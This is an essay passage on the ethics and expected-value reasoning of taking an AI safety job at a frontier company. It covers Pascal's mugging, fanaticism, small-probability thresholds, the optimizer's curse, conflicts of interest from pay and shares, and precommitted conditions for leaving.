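The trick works because a huge number can have a short description. One common way of assigning probabilities treats hypotheses as more likely when they are simpler to state, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. However sceptical you are, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

In a later version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the victim is Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal life was worth betting on. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) describes the mugger's offer as 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for Pascal's wallet. If Pascal thinks the man has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of keeping his word, he can expect an average of 1,000 happy days from handing it over. Bostrom's mugger insists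 that his powers are finite, so Pascal can't object that the reward is infinite, and he gives up the wallet.

Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for arguing from tiny chances of enormous effects, which he considers a mistake. He has said that people who worry about human extinction should not argue this way, because some other project will have a better chance of affecting the same outcome.

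In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox about a weekend he had spent at Google with people interested in effective charity. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he says they usually defended working on AI risk by arguing that even a tiny chance of reducing the danger would matter more than ending poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future.

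Matthews replied that the probabilities were made up. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives on average, or by about 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save practically nobody. He didn't think anyone could tell which figure was right.

In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander answers that 10⁻⁶⁶ is never a reasonable guess. He imagines a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, all just as two particular candidates tie in a presidential election and he wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Multiplying rough odds for these events gives 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who puts the effect of a donation at 10⁻⁶⁶ is calling it ten times less likely than all of them happening together. Alexander argues that people who have to invent numbers can still check whether they believe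 them, and that if they may add zeroes until an unwelcome conclusion goes away, they can escape any conclusion.

Alexander also wrote that the AI risk movement seldom uses the argument Matthews attacked, and *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that MIRI had rejected it years before. But Karnofsky (2016), who had studied MIRI as a possible recipient of donations, wrote that most of the supporters he met relied mainly on the claim that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity, so Matthews had probably described what he heard correctly.

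The engineer's uncertainty is much smaller than the uncertainty that troubled Matthews. Before she allowed for harm, her plausible answers ranged from 0.04 to 31 microdooms, or from about 300 to 250,000 expected lives. Matthews's two guesses differed by a factor of 10⁴⁹.

Her argument also differs from the mugger's because a low enough chance of success would defeat it. She isn't falling for a mugging as long as she counts only people alive today. With those 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 8 billion chance of success would save one life in expectation, and she could do better by giving a few thousand dollars to a malaria charity. With 10⁵² lives at stake, even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance would save a trillion in expectation, so almost no amount of doubt could count against the job.

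*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* defends safety work for a different reason, noting that people who work on AI safety often put the odds of extinction at 10 to 50 per cent or more, which "isn't Pascalian". That is true of the danger, but Matthews's complaint was about how much one contribution changes it, and the engineer's contribution is small however large the danger is.

### Risks people ordinarily act on

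A better defence is that people often act on chances as small as hers. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis proposes that people shouldn't worry about Pascal's mugging when the probability is at least one in a million, because they routinely guard against risks of that size and consider it prudent. The table below compares some of his estimates with the engineer's figure and the chance of deciding an election.

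| Event | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| An engine fails on a typical airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Someone who crosses a road without looking is seriously injured | 1 in 130,000 |
| The engineer prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 260,000 |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given flight | Less than 1 in a million |
| A planet-killing asteroid hits the Earth in a given century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
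| An average American vote decided the 2008 presidential election | 1 in 60 million |

Pilots rehearse for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the training might cope anyway, so each precaution lowers an already tiny risk by only a fraction, but nobody thinks pilots are foolish to practise.

These comparisons show that a chance of 1 in 260,000 is not too small to think about, but they don't show that it justifies a career. Looking both ways takes a couple of seconds, and people cross roads thousands of times. On Lewis's estimate, someone who crossed once a day for 70 years without looking would expect about 0.2 serious injuries. The engineer, by contrast, gets one attempt that takes years. Lewis would accept that those years matter. He says airlines may spend too much on safety, but if so, it is because the benefits don't justify the expense,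 and we can find that out only by multiplying.

One reader suggested a different test, which treats small probabilities as suspect only when nobody has solid grounds for them. If an astronomer with good data showed that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, we could take that number at face value. The engineer's estimate passes Lewis's test of size but does poorly on this one. Lewis replied that she should lower her estimate as far as such doubts justify, then treat it like any other probability. That seems right, since otherwise she might count the same doubt twice, once in the estimate and again when she refuses to act on it.

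### The devil's trades

If multiplying value by probability gives absurd results when the probability is small enough, a better theory should avoid them. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to find a theory that does.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He then offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of success by 0.1 per cent of its current value. Each trade seems worth making because the prize grows so much for so little added risk. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

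Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing such gambles must do one of three things, and each has a price.

A theory that accepts all the trades is called reckless. Wilkinson calls almost the same view fanaticism. It holds that any chance of a large enough prize, however small the chance, is better than any guaranteed good, however great. A reckless person would give up any finite good for even the smallest chance of an infinite one.

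Recklessness also causes problems with gambles whose payoffs have no upper limit. A lottery ticket might pay 2 units of value with a chance of one-half, 4 with a chance of one-quarter, 8 with a chance of one-eighth, and so on for ever. Its expected value is infinite, but every possible payout is finite. An expected-value maximiser would therefore swap any winnings for a new ticket, although the new ticket is no better than the old one was. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a problem of this kind, including theories that reject expected value.

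A theory can instead reject one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. This implies that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny extra risk. To show how odd this is, they describe a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose you could change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. That is plainly an improvement, because a win will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. Now repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 rounds, a winning ticket saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people 99 per cent of the time and nobody the rest of the time. A timid theory can rank this last raffle no higher than the original, but it must then reject at least one change that looked obviously good.

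Another option is to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Someone who takes this view can approve every trade and still hold that the last ticket is no better than the first. The usual objection is that she may be willing to trade her way back to where she started. If she would pay a little for each trade, and a little more to swap the last ticket for the first, the devil can repeat the trades and take her money indefinitely.

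Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend any of the three. Wilkinson chooses fanaticism, which he agrees is counterintuitive, but he doubts that our intuitions about small chances deserve much trust. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

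He then argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept something worse. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a 90 per cent chance of saving two. If we double the number of lives in each option, she should presumably keep the same preference, because each extra life is worth as much as the ones before it. Opponents of fanaticism must either drop this principle or let their judgements change drastically with tiny differences in probability.

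Wilkinson also thinks that for people who reject fanaticism, what we should do must depend on events that nobody can affect. One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has an upper limit, so that each extra happy life adds less as the total grows. But then a donor's best choice of charity today may depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, because that affects how close the world already is to the limit.

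I find neither side's bill of costs decisive for a safety job, because fanaticism is a claim about probabilities without any lower limit.

 A person can reject the devil's last ticket, with its one chance in 10²¹, and still accept a chance of 1 in 260,000.

Someone can also accept fanaticism and turn the job down. Getting from certainty to a 1 in 260,000 chance takes about 12,500 of the devil's small reductions. If the first ticket saves one life and the last saves 8 billion, the number of lives has to grow by only about 0.18 per cent at each step, while the chance falls by 0.1 per cent. Each trade still raises expected value, but by far less than the devil's offers, which were hard to refuse because each multiplied the payoff by ten. A fairly cautious person could decline these smaller trades without being timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

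### Treating small probabilities as zero

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, suggested this in a letter of 1714. Later in the century, the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk Buffon thought such a man ignores. Monton sets his threshold far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks other people may reasonably choose a different one.

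The friend's claim of 1 in 10,000 equals Buffon's threshold. The engineer's own estimate is about 26 times too small to count by Buffon's standard, but more than 7 billion times larger than Monton's standard requires.

Buffon's example is a poor guide to what people should ignore. A man of 56 may not think about dying today, but a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to about 3.6 per cent over a year, so he would be sensible to buy life insurance. A threshold also tempts people to choose an estimate low enough to let them ignore a risk. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* imagines how easily the physicist Enrico Fermi could have put the chance of nuclear weapons at one in ten thousand and said it wasn't practical to worry about such a small probability.

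A defender of thresholds might say that people can't calculate exact probabilities, so we must let them treat very small ones as zero. Wilkinson answers that we would have to be just as lenient about the threshold itself. If people may ignore any probability below 1 in 10,000, they may also ignore one slightly above it, and by repeating this step they could ignore any probability at all.

Another problem with the simple rule is that any outcome can be divided into unlikely pieces. An AI catastrophe could happen in a million ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole danger. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, and each group only if its combined probability is below the threshold. This version still gives strange results near the threshold. Creating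 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

On this improved version, the engineer would still count her effect even with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Success and failure, at 20 and 80 per cent, are both far above the threshold, so she has no reason under the rule to ignore the fact that taking the job raises the chance of success to 20.00038 per cent. She would ignore it only if she applied the threshold to the probability that she personally makes the difference.

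Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues more modestly that our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a very unlikely event from an impossible one, and that this sometimes justifies rounding the probability down to zero. This challenges the engineer more seriously than Buffon's argument does, since she has no data that could distinguish 3.8 microdooms from 0.1. But with evidence this coarse, her effect could as easily be larger than she estimates as smaller, so she would need another reason to round it to zero.

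### One researcher's chance or the whole field's

Safety researchers, like Parfit's nuclear engineers, could do great harm together if each ignored their own effect whenever its probability fell below some threshold. On the engineer's formula, the 1,100 people already in the field have each reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 9,000. If they all ignored probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and left, and their work so far went to waste, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 12 percentage points, a loss of 960 million expected lives.

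In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat the case for protecting the distant future. One objection she considers is that a single person is too unlikely to make a difference. She answers that people who each reason this way can together produce a result they all think is worse, so they should consider what they can do collectively. Lewis similarly points out that we could dismiss each glance before crossing a road as pointless, but would not want everyone to stop looking.

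The engineer still decides only for herself, so she can't claim the field's 12 points as her own. But she can use the field's chance to judge whether the project is too unlikely to bother with, and at 12 per cent it clearly isn't. She can then use her own chance to judge how much she would add. This lets her ignore muggers without ignoring safety work. A mugger's promise doesn't become more believable when a million people pay him, because if he has no magic powers, they all waste their money.

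Choosing the right group is harder when the whole field's chance of helping is in doubt. If someone thinks that all the safety research in the world has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping, adding up the contributions won't reassure them.

### Wanting to make the difference yourself

Even someone who accepts all this may dislike a career that almost certainly changes nothing. Suppose the engineer could instead earn enough to give $40,000 a year for four years to a charity that saves a life for every $4,000. She could be fairly sure of saving about 40 people. Many people would prefer that to a 1 in 260,000 chance of saving everyone, although the expected value of the donations is about 750 times smaller.

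Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill object that someone who wants above all to be sure of having made a difference is confusing two desires. She is partly concerned with her own role, and this can conflict with the benevolent desire for the world to go well.

Avoiding personal failure and saving the most lives conflict most clearly when many people choose at once. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 1 in 100 chance of saving 200. If they all play safe, they save 10,000 people. If they all gamble, about 100 succeed, saving around 20,000 people, and the chance that they save fewer than 10,000 is less than one in a million. When all the donors play safe, each avoids a 99 per cent chance of saving no one, but about 10,000 more people die than if they had all gambled.

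The same preference can mislead a person acting alone. Suppose a ship is equally likely to sink east or west of an island. The island's lifeboat is in the west, where it would save ten people, but nobody would survive a wreck in the east. If you move the lifeboat east, it will save ten people there, and a rowing boat left behind could save one in the west. Moving it is better, because the chance of saving ten is still one-half and the worse outcome improves from no survivors to one. But if the ship then sinks in the west, nine people will die who would otherwise have lived, so someone very afraid of making things worse would leave the lifeboat where it is.

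The case of the 10,000 donors only partly fits AI safety. The donors' gambles are independent, so together they are almost sure to succeed. Safety researchers share one gamble, and the figures above imply an 88 per cent chance that the whole field makes no difference. A person who dislikes risk can still have good reason to join them. If she is cautious about what happens to the world, rather than about whether her own work makes a difference, she should care more than an expected-value maximiser does about avoiding the worst outcome, and extinction is close to the worst.

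Even so, some allowance for personal feeling is sensible. An engineer who can't stay motivated by a 1 in 260,000 chance will do worse research, which lowers the chance further. Alexander, who defends taking strange calculations seriously, gives less than a third of his donations to reducing existential risk. He says he can't justify this and calls it a "sanity-preserving exception".

### Counting future generations

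These sums leave out people who are not yet born. Some philosophers think that is correct, because a person who never exists loses nothing. Others think a happy life in the distant future matters as much as one today. If they are right, and Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives has even a 1 per cent chance of being right, the engineer's 3.8 microdooms are worth more than 10⁴⁴ lives.

At that size, the calculation starts to resemble the mugger's. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible claims about how many people may live in the future, and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect them, rather than on magic powers. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, almost anything could be worth doing for their sake, and a respectable probability no longer sets the engineer's job apart.

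The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which is that humanity may not last long enough for the future to be so valuable. Surviving one danger does not protect people from the next. If each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is:

(1 − r) ÷ r

With a constant extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect to survive 4 more centuries on average. If people eliminated the risk for the coming century only, the number would rise to 5. With a risk of 50 per cent, it would rise from 1 to 2. Removing all of one century's risk therefore adds exactly one expected century, however dangerous the world is.

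The next table applies this to the engineer, assuming that 10 billion people are born each century and that she averts 3.8 microdooms. The first column gives the assumed risk after humanity survives advanced AI. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Risk in each later century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives from taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 38,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 150,000 |
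| 10% | 9 | 340,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 3.8 million |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 380 million |

Even in the first row, counting future people more than doubles the 30,000 lives she started with. But the totals are far below 10⁴⁴, and they are smaller the more dangerous the later centuries are. People who are pessimistic about humanity's prospects in general therefore have less reason than optimists to appeal to a vast future.

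Those who still expect a vast future usually answer that the present is unusually dangerous. If humanity gets through the next century or two, they say, the risk will fall to almost nothing, perhaps because safe AI will help to prevent other disasters or because people will have spread to other planets. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall very steeply and fairly soon. If it stayed at 20 per cent a century for ten more centuries, humanity would have only about an 11 per cent chance of reaching the safe period. If the risk then settled at one in a million per century, the safe period would last a million centuries on average. With 10 billion births a century, that would be 10¹⁶ lives. To reach 10⁵², the engineer would have to assume a far larger population, a far lower risk, or both.

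## Comparing the job with the alternatives and deciding

The engineer reached her figure of 3.8 microdooms, or about 30,000 expected lives, by multiplying three guesses: how much one more researcher adds to the field, what share of that would not have happened without her, and how much remains once she allows for the harm she might do. The next table gives a low and a high value for each guess, and its last two columns show the result when she changes only that guess. All the values are illustrative.

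| Input | Low | Working value | High | Microdooms with the low value | Microdooms with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from one more researcher (microdooms) | 0.13 | 15.8 | 105 | 0.03 | 25 |
| Replacement factor | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 11 |
| Share left after possible harm | −20% | 80% | 100% | −0.9 | 4.7 |
| Result (microdooms) | −19 | 3.8 | 94 | – | – |

The low replacement factor fits a job with many nearly identical applicants, and the high one fits a job where the runner-up would do almost as much good elsewhere. The low value for harm is based on a 60 per cent chance of helping and a harm twice as large as the benefit.

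The worst result, −19, comes from combining the low value for harm with the high values for the other two inputs, not from setting every input low. This is the case of someone who is hard to replace, works in a field where research matters a great deal, and does more harm than good. If an able researcher is wrong about whether her work helps, she therefore does more harm than a mediocre one would.

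The gain from one more researcher affects the answer most, changing it by a factor of about 800, while the replacement factor changes it by a factor of 18. Only the allowance for harm can make the answer negative. But the engineer can do almost nothing to improve her guess about the gain, because nobody has measured it. She can learn something about her replaceability by asking the recruiter a few questions, and she can reduce the chance of harm by choosing her projects carefully. Her time is better spent on those two, even though they affect the answer less.

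### Why a high estimate deserves suspicion

Suppose she has two offers, each really worth 3 microdooms. Each of her estimates is equally likely to be correct, ten times too low or ten times too high. She takes the job with the higher estimate, so five times in nine she will expect 30 microdooms from a job worth 3. With three such offers, this happens 70 per cent of the time.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a typical error of one unit. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the one with the largest upward error. With ten options, the highest would average about 1.5.

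The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is much better than the rest, because that option will usually win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a faulty simulation had produced some of their original numbers, but this finding held after they corrected them. Safety jobs that suit the same person may well be similar in value, and the curse is worst when options are similar.

The engineer has probably made more of these choices than she remembers. She picked AI over other causes, then research over policy, and then this company over others, each time partly because it looked best. Deciding without arithmetic would not have protected her from the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) points out that informal thinking also involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option.

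GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky made a related argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was responding to donors who chose charities with an explicit formula, many of whose inputs were guesses. He said they should combine the formula's answer with a prior, which is what they would have expected before calculating. He doubted that people could often make this adjustment with another formula, and thought that most who tried adjusted far too little, even when they believed they were being conservative.

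*My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates* says Karnofsky rejects any method that relies on rough estimates alone and gives no preference to better-grounded ones. He did not object to maximising expected value as such. He later suggested that donors check whether an option meets some minimum estimated cost-effectiveness and, above that minimum, pay more attention to the quality of the evidence than to the size of the estimate.

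A reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, where the logarithmic estimate first appeared, pointed out that people who work on global health struggle to get their calculations right, even though they can check them against results much more easily than safety researchers can. The reader was therefore much more sceptical of very high estimates for AI safety, but still thought the work critical.

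### Correcting one estimate

The friend's claim of 100 microdooms is a good one to correct. Suppose that before she heard it, the engineer would have guessed that a job like this averts about 1 microdoom, and that she considers his claim exactly as uncertain as her own guess. Both could be wrong by a large multiple, so she should average them on a log scale:

(log₁₀ 1 + log₁₀ 100) ÷ 2 = (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1, and 10¹ = 10 microdooms.

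An ordinary average would give 50.5 and almost ignore her prior. When the two figures are not equally uncertain, she gives the claim a weight of:

w = (spread of the prior)² ÷ ((spread of the prior)² + (spread of the claim)²)

Spread means the standard deviation on the log scale. If the claim's spread is twice the prior's, the claim gets a weight of one-fifth and the estimate is 2.5 microdooms. If its spread is half the prior's, the claim gets a weight of four-fifths and the estimate is 40 microdooms.

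The estimate of 10 microdooms is a median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. Expected value depends on the mean, which is higher because the true figure could exceed 10 by far more than it could fall short. If each spread is a factor of ten, the mean is about 38 microdooms, and more than half of that comes from an 8 per cent chance that the job averts over 100. Someone who maximises expected value is therefore relying mainly on the unlikely cases about which she knows least.

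The correction also depends on the prior, and the engineer has no good source for one. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a similar paper published a year after theirs. Both papers use hierarchical models, which estimate the prior from the whole set of options under comparison. An oil company with results from 200 wells could get a good estimate this way, but the engineer has only a handful of offers and no record of how many microdooms earlier recruits averted.

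If she applied the same correction to her own 3.8 microdooms, the estimate would fall to about 1.9. She has less reason to correct her own estimate than her friend's claim, because she chose a middling value for the field's effect, not the most favourable one. The correction also wouldn't change the order of her options if she were equally unsure about all of them. But it should make her wary of a job that comes out far ahead on much weaker evidence than its rivals have.

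### Salary and shares

The engineer may also make mistakes that favour the answer she wants. If she overestimates each of the three inputs by 50%, her result will be about 3.4 times the correct figure, though none of the three errors would look unreasonable on its own.

Pay can make people want a particular answer. One online commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, far more than most non-profits or governments pay. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes discovering that such a sum can influence a person who doesn't feel greedy.

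Jay Bailey was applying for several jobs, including one on a frontier company's safety team. He had enough money and lived well below his means. He didn't think he needed a precaution, but he took one anyway, promising several people close to him that if he joined such a team, he would donate everything he earned above the salary of a less lucrative job. He almost immediately became much less interested in the company job, though he didn't yet have an offer. He noticed the money's influence only by comparing how he felt before and after the promise.

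Another explanation, suggested by one reader, is that giving away a large sum feels like a loss, while never earning it does not. If so, the promise may have added a dislike as well as removed an attraction. Bailey is also only one man reporting on himself. But the test is easy to repeat, and the engineer would learn something if her enthusiasm fell too.

Bailey doesn't think people should generally give up the reward for earning more. He recommends the promise when someone stands to gain financially by joining powerful people who may be doing harm. He compares this to an animal advocate who triples her pay by joining a meat producer to lobby for better practices. She might be right to take the job, but she should be very suspicious of her reasons.

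Shares create a more lasting conflict of interest than salary. If the engineer holds $1 million of shares and delaying a model would lower their price by 10 per cent, a warning that leads to the delay would cost her $100,000. Her salary would stay the same unless someone at the company resented the warning and penalised her for it.

Promising the shares to charity removes only part of the conflict. If she cares about the charity, she still wants the price to rise. An Anthropic employee has described a scheme in which the company matches later recruits' donations one to one, up to a quarter of their equity, and early employees' donations three to one, up to half of their equity. Because of the match, an employee who pledges shares could care about more money that depends on the share price than one who keeps them all.

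### Why the size of the catastrophe cancels out

To compare safety work with the earlier example of donating to a malaria charity, which would save about 40 people, the engineer can multiply the chance that their work prevents the catastrophe by the 8 billion people at risk. Safety work saves more people in expectation if the catastrophe threatens more than about 10.5 million.

Multiplying by the stakes can't help her choose between two safety jobs. Let V be the value at stake, a the amount by which one job raises the chance of success and b the amount by which the other does. Then:

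(a × V) ÷ (b × V) = a ÷ b

V appears in the value of both jobs, so it cancels when she compares them. Whether she puts the stakes at 8 billion lives or 10⁵², the better job is the one that averts more microdooms. The possibility that everyone could die is a reason to work on AI safety somewhere, but it doesn't favor a company over a non-profit or a government institute.

Much of her uncertainty also cancels out when she compares jobs within the field, because her guess about how much one more researcher adds applies to all of them, as does any adjustment for a low starting chance of success. She still has to estimate how useful her work would be in each job, how replaceable she would be and how likely she would be to do harm. The next table compares three offers using illustrative numbers.

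| | Company | Government institute | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of her work, compared with the company | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Replacement factor | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Share left after possible harm | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Microdooms averted | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives reasons for some of these differences. Researchers inside a company may have stronger models, more computing power and more information, which can make their work more effective. Government bodies find it harder to recruit because they pay less, so a good candidate who turns down a government job may be harder to replace.

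In this example, the company leads the institute by almost a fifth. If one more researcher gains only 0.13 microdooms instead of 15.8, both figures fall to about 0.03, but the company still leads by the same proportion, so the uncertainty that dominated the first table doesn't affect this choice. But raising the institute's replacement factor from 0.45 to 0.55 would put the institute ahead, at 3.9 microdooms. A small bias towards the better-paid job could easily produce a lead as narrow as the company's.

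The stakes do affect how much effort she should put into the decision. The gap between the company and the institute is about 0.6 microdooms, or 4,700 expected lives, so it would be worth spending two weeks interviewing people who have worked at both. The stakes also may not cancel out if the jobs protect against different dangers. If the institute would have her work on engineered pandemics, she has to compare the two dangers as well as her effect on each.

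### Two people who chose differently

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher mentioned earlier, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in humanity's extinction or disempowerment.

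He could not use his double-digit estimate of the danger to decide where to work, because it would have been just as high if he had stayed where he was. His case for the role was that it suited his background and that he wanted direct experience of problems he had written about from a distance. He also acknowledged that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and that better instructions won't help with those. He gave this objection to his project some weight but thought the work was worth trying.

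Much of his doubt was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he chose not to publish his reasoning about that, so outsiders can't check the comparison that matters most. What he published is still useful to the engineer because it shows how he dealt with several conflicts before he started. Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he couldn't do the public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

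He accepted shares for the time being, despite the conflict of interest, because he also valued the donations, security and freedom the money could provide, and might want to help his family with it. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and to reconsider once he knew the job better. By then, however, he would be judging from inside the company, with more money at stake.

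Bailey was choosing between Google DeepMind and a new Australian government institute for AI safety. When he described the choice, he thought he would very likely join the institute and was waiting for a security clearance. He hoped to steer its research towards reducing the risk of extinction, as an early recruit can.

Bailey listed three ways the company job could turn out badly. His research might advance AI's abilities more than its safety. It might mainly protect the company's reputation or profits. Or his colleagues might wrongly persuade him that the problem was easy, after which he would probably end up in one of the first two situations. Even if he avoided all of these, he wrote, the company job would have to reduce the risk by more than anything else he could do. This is the right standard, and it is stricter than asking whether the job does any good.

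One commenter argued in favour of the company job that, if the two jobs were about equally useful, Bailey could take the better-paid one and give the difference in pay to safety projects short of money. On the engineer's figures, a donation that brought one more full-time researcher into a non-profit would avert about 8.5 microdooms, more than twice what Bailey would avert by doing the company job herself. But that would require a suitable candidate who would otherwise have left the field. Another commenter warned that the companies' high salaries push up pay across AI safety and use up charitable money.

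The two men had different skills and offers, so neither decision shows which kind of job is better. Both treated the company as one option among several.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' formal recommendation on working at a frontier AI company is "it's complicated". The charity thinks that some of its readers could do the most good at one of these companies, and that some roles there could be extremely harmful. It first published its advice in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024, after events at the companies had made it more worried about such jobs.

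80,000 Hours is most favourable to jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risks, including safety research, information security and work on how a company releases its models. It recommends avoiding most other roles, such as marketing, fundraising and making models more powerful, unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company's leadership as a force for good. The engineer has been offered one of the favoured jobs. But 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for such jobs to try for different ones, so she should check that her contract describes the work she discussed.

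The charity also values what people learn in these jobs, which the engineer's figure of 3.8 microdooms doesn't include. Early in a career, skills and contacts can matter more than immediate results. They are less useful if advanced AI arrives before she can use them, and the same experience can make some later jobs harder to get. For example, governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they have to judge.

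80,000 Hours says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that someone who gets an offer should expect to do the work better than the next candidate. That is reasonable for a person deciding whether a job is harmful. But the engineer can't ignore replaceability when she compares safety jobs, because it is one of the few things that differ between them.

Three surveys of people whom the charity regards as experts inform the advice. The earliest, 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI's abilities, and 11 replied. Their answers ranged from refusing to publish anything that helps the companies to advising students not to worry because few of their projects matter much. The charity picked the participants for their range of views, so the replies are more useful for their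 arguments than for showing how common each view is. The question also concerned a more dangerous kind of job than the engineer's.

Several of the experts worried about how such a job affects the person who takes it. One had noticed that people at AI companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected wishful thinking and conformity. Another would not have been surprised if a recruit came to think the risk was exaggerated without hearing any argument that would have convinced her when she started.

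80,000 Hours also discloses a possible conflict of interest. Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in the company. The advice hardly promotes these companies, but readers should know about the connection. 80,000 Hours' comparison of the companies also dates mostly from 2024, so the engineer should find current answers to its questions.

### Agreeing with yourself when to leave

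80,000 Hours tells people who take these jobs to be ready to quit. The engineer will find this harder after a year, when she has friends on the team, a half-finished project and shares that she loses if she goes. She should therefore write down her conditions for leaving before she accepts, and give a copy to someone outside the company. For example, she might decide to leave if:

- the company moves her to work that mainly makes its models more powerful or easier to sell, and won't move her back within three months
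- managers release a model that failed a safety threshold, after changing the threshold without a technical reason she finds credible
- the company stops her from giving her own opinion of the danger in public
- she finds another job that she thinks would do half as much good again.

She also needs to decide what would count as evidence that she has no influence, because she will always be able to think of a reason to wait a little longer. Suppose she starts out thinking there is an even chance that the company is receptive to safety work. If it is, she gives her team a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one new safeguard into use in the first year. If it isn't, she gives the team 20 per cent. After a year without any, the chance that the company is receptive is:

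(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 27 per cent.

If the job averts 7.6 microdooms at a receptive company and none at an unreceptive one, her original average was 3.8. After one bad year, it drops to about 2.1. That is below the institute's 3.2, so she would be justified in moving if the institute still had a place for her. These probabilities are illustrative, but if she writes down her own before she starts, she can't adjust them afterwards to fit what happened.

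Somebody else should help judge the evidence. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. The commenter also asked how people could test objectively whether a job was changing them. The engineer could ask a friend who doesn't work in AI to interview her now and a year from now, then compare the recordings. Bailey gave anyone permission to ask, even in front of other people, whether he was keeping his promise about money.

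She also has to be able to afford to leave. If she lives on what the institute would have paid her and saves or donates the rest, she can move there without cutting her spending. She should also read the contract for anything that restricts her after she leaves. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement.

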